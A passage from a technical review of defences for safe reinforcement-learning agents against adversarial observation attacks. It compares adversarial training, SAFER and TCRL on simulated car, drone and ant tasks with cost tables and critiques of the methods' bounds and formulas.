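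The training also reduced the car's clean reward, its reward without an attack, from 447 to 270. Across the six tasks, training against the maximum-cost attack reduced clean reward by between 10 and 56 per cent. Part of this loss comes from keeping a safety margin. Another part may come from scoring the agents only on attacked runs, so that they adapt to the attacker's interference. In Car-Run, these agents earned 506 without an attack and 553 under the attack they had trained against.

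Agents trained against the maximum-reward attack stayed within the limit under all five attacks in three tasks, while those trained against the maximum-cost attack did so only in Car-Run. This is the opposite of what the guarantees would lead us to expect, probably because the practical maximum-reward attack was often more harmful than the maximum-cost attack and so came closer to the worst case.

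The loss of reward also depends on the training method. In Car-Circle, FOCOPS agents trained against the maximum-reward attack earned about the same reward as undefended FOCOPS agents (306 versus 304) and kept their cost below 2 under the three attacks tested. But PPO-Lagrangian agents earned 447, so the undefended FOCOPS agents may already have been cautious.

Training with random noise is a poor substitute for training against these attacks. In Car-Run, noise-trained agents still had a cost of 184 under the maximum-cost attack. In Car-Circle, they had a cost of 104 under the MAD attack, compared with 5 for undefended agents.

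### A retest with another attack

All of these tests used the perturbation size from training, and the two strongest attacks were the ones used in adversarial training. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* used the attack built from 20 recordings of safe runs to retest agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average cost at ε = 0.10.

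| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained against maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty with MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty with maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty with maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

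The ranking was almost reversed in the retest. Adversarial training reduced the cost by only a third in Car-Circle and did worse than no defence in Drone-Run, while the penalty paired with the maximum-cost attack nearly eliminated the cost in both. The retest left out one agent because it earned almost no reward even without an attack.

The perturbations were twice the size Liu and colleagues report using in training for the car and four times the size for the drone, so no guarantee from training would have applied. Drone-Run also lasted up to 300 steps in the retest, compared with 100 in training. The researchers tested smaller and larger perturbations, but they report the cost for each defence only at a perturbation size of 0.10, so their results don't show how much of the failure comes from perturbation size and how much from the new attack.

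The Drone-Run comparison also has a weak baseline, because the new attack, without access to the drone's own network, harmed the undefended drone less than random noise did. The costs of 108 and 210 show that the drones remained very unsafe at this perturbation size after adversarial training, but with this baseline they don't show that the training made the drones easier to attack.

The best result in Car-Circle needs the same caution. Liu and colleagues had tested five agents trained with that penalty, and their average cost was 91 under the maximum-cost attack at half the perturbation size. The standard deviation was 17, which is too small for any of the five to have been close to safe. If the released agent was one of them, its cost of 0.8 means the new attack failed on an agent that an older attack could make unsafe. Even the new attack raised the agent's cost to 7.5 when it had access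 to the agent's network.

The retest also used only one trained agent for each defence in each task, so the figures partly reflect differences between individual agents. Protection again reduced performance. In Drone-Run, the reported clean reward was 553 with penalty training, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone. Flying at half the usual speed leaves a drone well below the speed limit.

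Cautious agents can be safer under attack even without training against attacks. In Car-Run, FOCOPS agents that earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian agent had no cost under the new attack at ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.20, their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian agent. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, FOCOPS agents had a cost of 27 under the maximum-cost attack at an ε of only 0.05, so caution may not protect an agent against an attacker with a critic.

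### Training without attacked runs

Adversarial training is easy in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean repeatedly deceiving a car until it learned to stay in its lane. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes SAFER, a method that never attacks the agent while it acts. SAFER builds on CVPO and learns from stored runs with true observations.

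For each stored state, SAFER first computes an improved distribution over actions:

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp[(Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a)) / η].

Actions with high reward and low cost become more likely. The multiplier λ keeps the expected cost within the limit, and η controls how far the new distribution may move from the current policy. Suppose the car in the four-action task starts by taking each action a quarter of the time. With λ at 0.4 and η at 2, the improved distribution has the car brake 9 per cent of the time, drive slowly 67 per cent, drive fast 24 per cent and almost never swerve. The expected cost is then 4.9, just within the limit of 5.

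The policy network then learns to reproduce this distribution from examples. It trains on each example twice, once with the true observation and once with the false one that the maximum-cost attack would choose. The false observation is only computed, so nobody has to feed it to a robot in operation. A further constraint keeps the response to the false observation close to the old policy's response to the true one. Unlike the standard penalty, SAFER therefore also moves the response to false observations towards an action distribution that takes cost into account.

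The examples with true observations are essential. If an attacker makes two different states look the same, policies that differ on true observations can behave identically under attack, so training on attacked observations alone doesn't fully determine how the agent behaves when it isn't under attack. Removing the examples with true observations in Car-Circle reduced average reward from 302 to 11. Removing the constraint on changes of action raised the average cost from 0.14 to 23.5.

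SAFER kept the average cost at or below 1.5 in three tasks under both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

| Task | Clean reward, CVPO | Clean reward, SAFER | Cost under maximum cost, CVPO | Cost under maximum cost, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 297 | 259 | 57.2 | 0.1 |
| Drone-Run | 347 | 193 | 63.5 | 0.6 |
| Ant-Run | 687 | 496 | 86.0 | 0.8 |

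Adding attacked runs directly to CVPO's training was much less successful. The resulting agents earned almost no reward in Car-Circle, and in Drone-Run and Ant-Run they had costs of 38 and 79 without any attack. SAFER also had far fewer violations during training than adversarial training for the same reward. However, it takes more computation and depends on a cost critic, which is hard to train when violations are rare and tasks are long.

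The paper derives a bound on SAFER's cost under attack, but it is as loose as the earlier ones. When γ is 0.995, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost unless the distance between the attacked new policy and the unattacked old one is below about 0.0025 in every state. Training limits only the average of this distance over states, and only for the false observations that its own attack selects. The evidence for SAFER is therefore experimental, and the test attacks use the same kind of critic as the training attack.

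### Perturbations linked over time

*TCRL*, the 2026 method of Xu and colleagues, concerns attackers whose false readings drift. Their example is a light beside the road that shines into a car's camera and slowly brightens until the car mistakes the glare for a lane marking. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the attack must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖.

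The first condition prevents sudden jumps, but the second loosens the first at every step. Suppose a reading can be wrong by at most 0.05, ε̄ starts at 0.01 and α is 0.1. After about 20 steps at close to full strength, the attacker is allowed to jump from one extreme to the other, so the link no longer restricts anything.

An attack that obeys this rule and stays within ε of the true observation is also an ordinary attack of size ε. The link therefore can't make the strongest attack stronger, although a slow drift may be harder to notice. An agent that is safe under the exact maximum-cost attack is safe under every linked attack of the same size.

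To estimate the worst case, TCRL trains a cost critic that assumes the attack will continue. It finds upper and lower limits on the actions that the policy could take from any observation within ε, then assumes the most harmful action in that range at the next state:

Q(s,a) = average of [c + γ max Q(s′,a′)].

This would correct the main flaw in the practical maximum-cost attack. The range depends only on the current state and a fixed ε, so it covers both ordinary and linked attacks. But the attacker's search in the appendix uses a radius of ε̄_t, which keeps growing, so the estimate doesn't cover an attack that grows beyond ε.

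More seriously, the formula printed for training gives the target as c + γ min Q(s′,a′), with a minimum where the operator has a maximum. A critic trained that way would estimate costs as if every later false observation helped the agent. In the earlier example of the car at the edge of the road, the maximum gives 10, the cost of the ditch, and the minimum gives 0. A car that an attacker can drive into the ditch could then meet the cost limit.

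A minimum would be correct for reward, where the worst case is the lowest value. The proof in the appendix also uses a reward and a minimum, so the formula was probably adapted from a method for standard agents without changing the minimum to a maximum. The proof that repeated updates converge works for either version, so it doesn't reveal the error. The experiments don't show which version the code uses either, although removing the worst-case constraint raised the cost in all four tasks.

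TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards are correlated and how quickly the spread of recent rewards changes. Xu and colleagues intend these limits to stop attackers from learning the reward pattern, but an attacker who already has a reward critic wouldn't need to learn it.

One study compared TCRL with agents trained against the maximum-cost attack, in tests with a car and a rolling ball. The study's linked attack tries to raise cost and lower reward at the same time. The table gives average costs.

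| Task | Maximum-cost attack, adversarial training | Maximum-cost attack, TCRL | Linked attack, adversarial training | Linked attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Each defence did better in every task against the attack it was designed for. The linked attack, which Xu and colleagues call the worst case, was often weaker against undefended agents than the maximum-cost attack. In Car-Circle it caused a cost of only 2.72 in undefended agents, so TCRL's 2.38 there is little evidence of protection. In Car-Run it raised the TCRL agents' reward from 760 to 900, although the attack is meant to lower reward. The strongest support for TCRL comes from Ball-Run, where the linked attack caused a cost of 242 in undefended agents.
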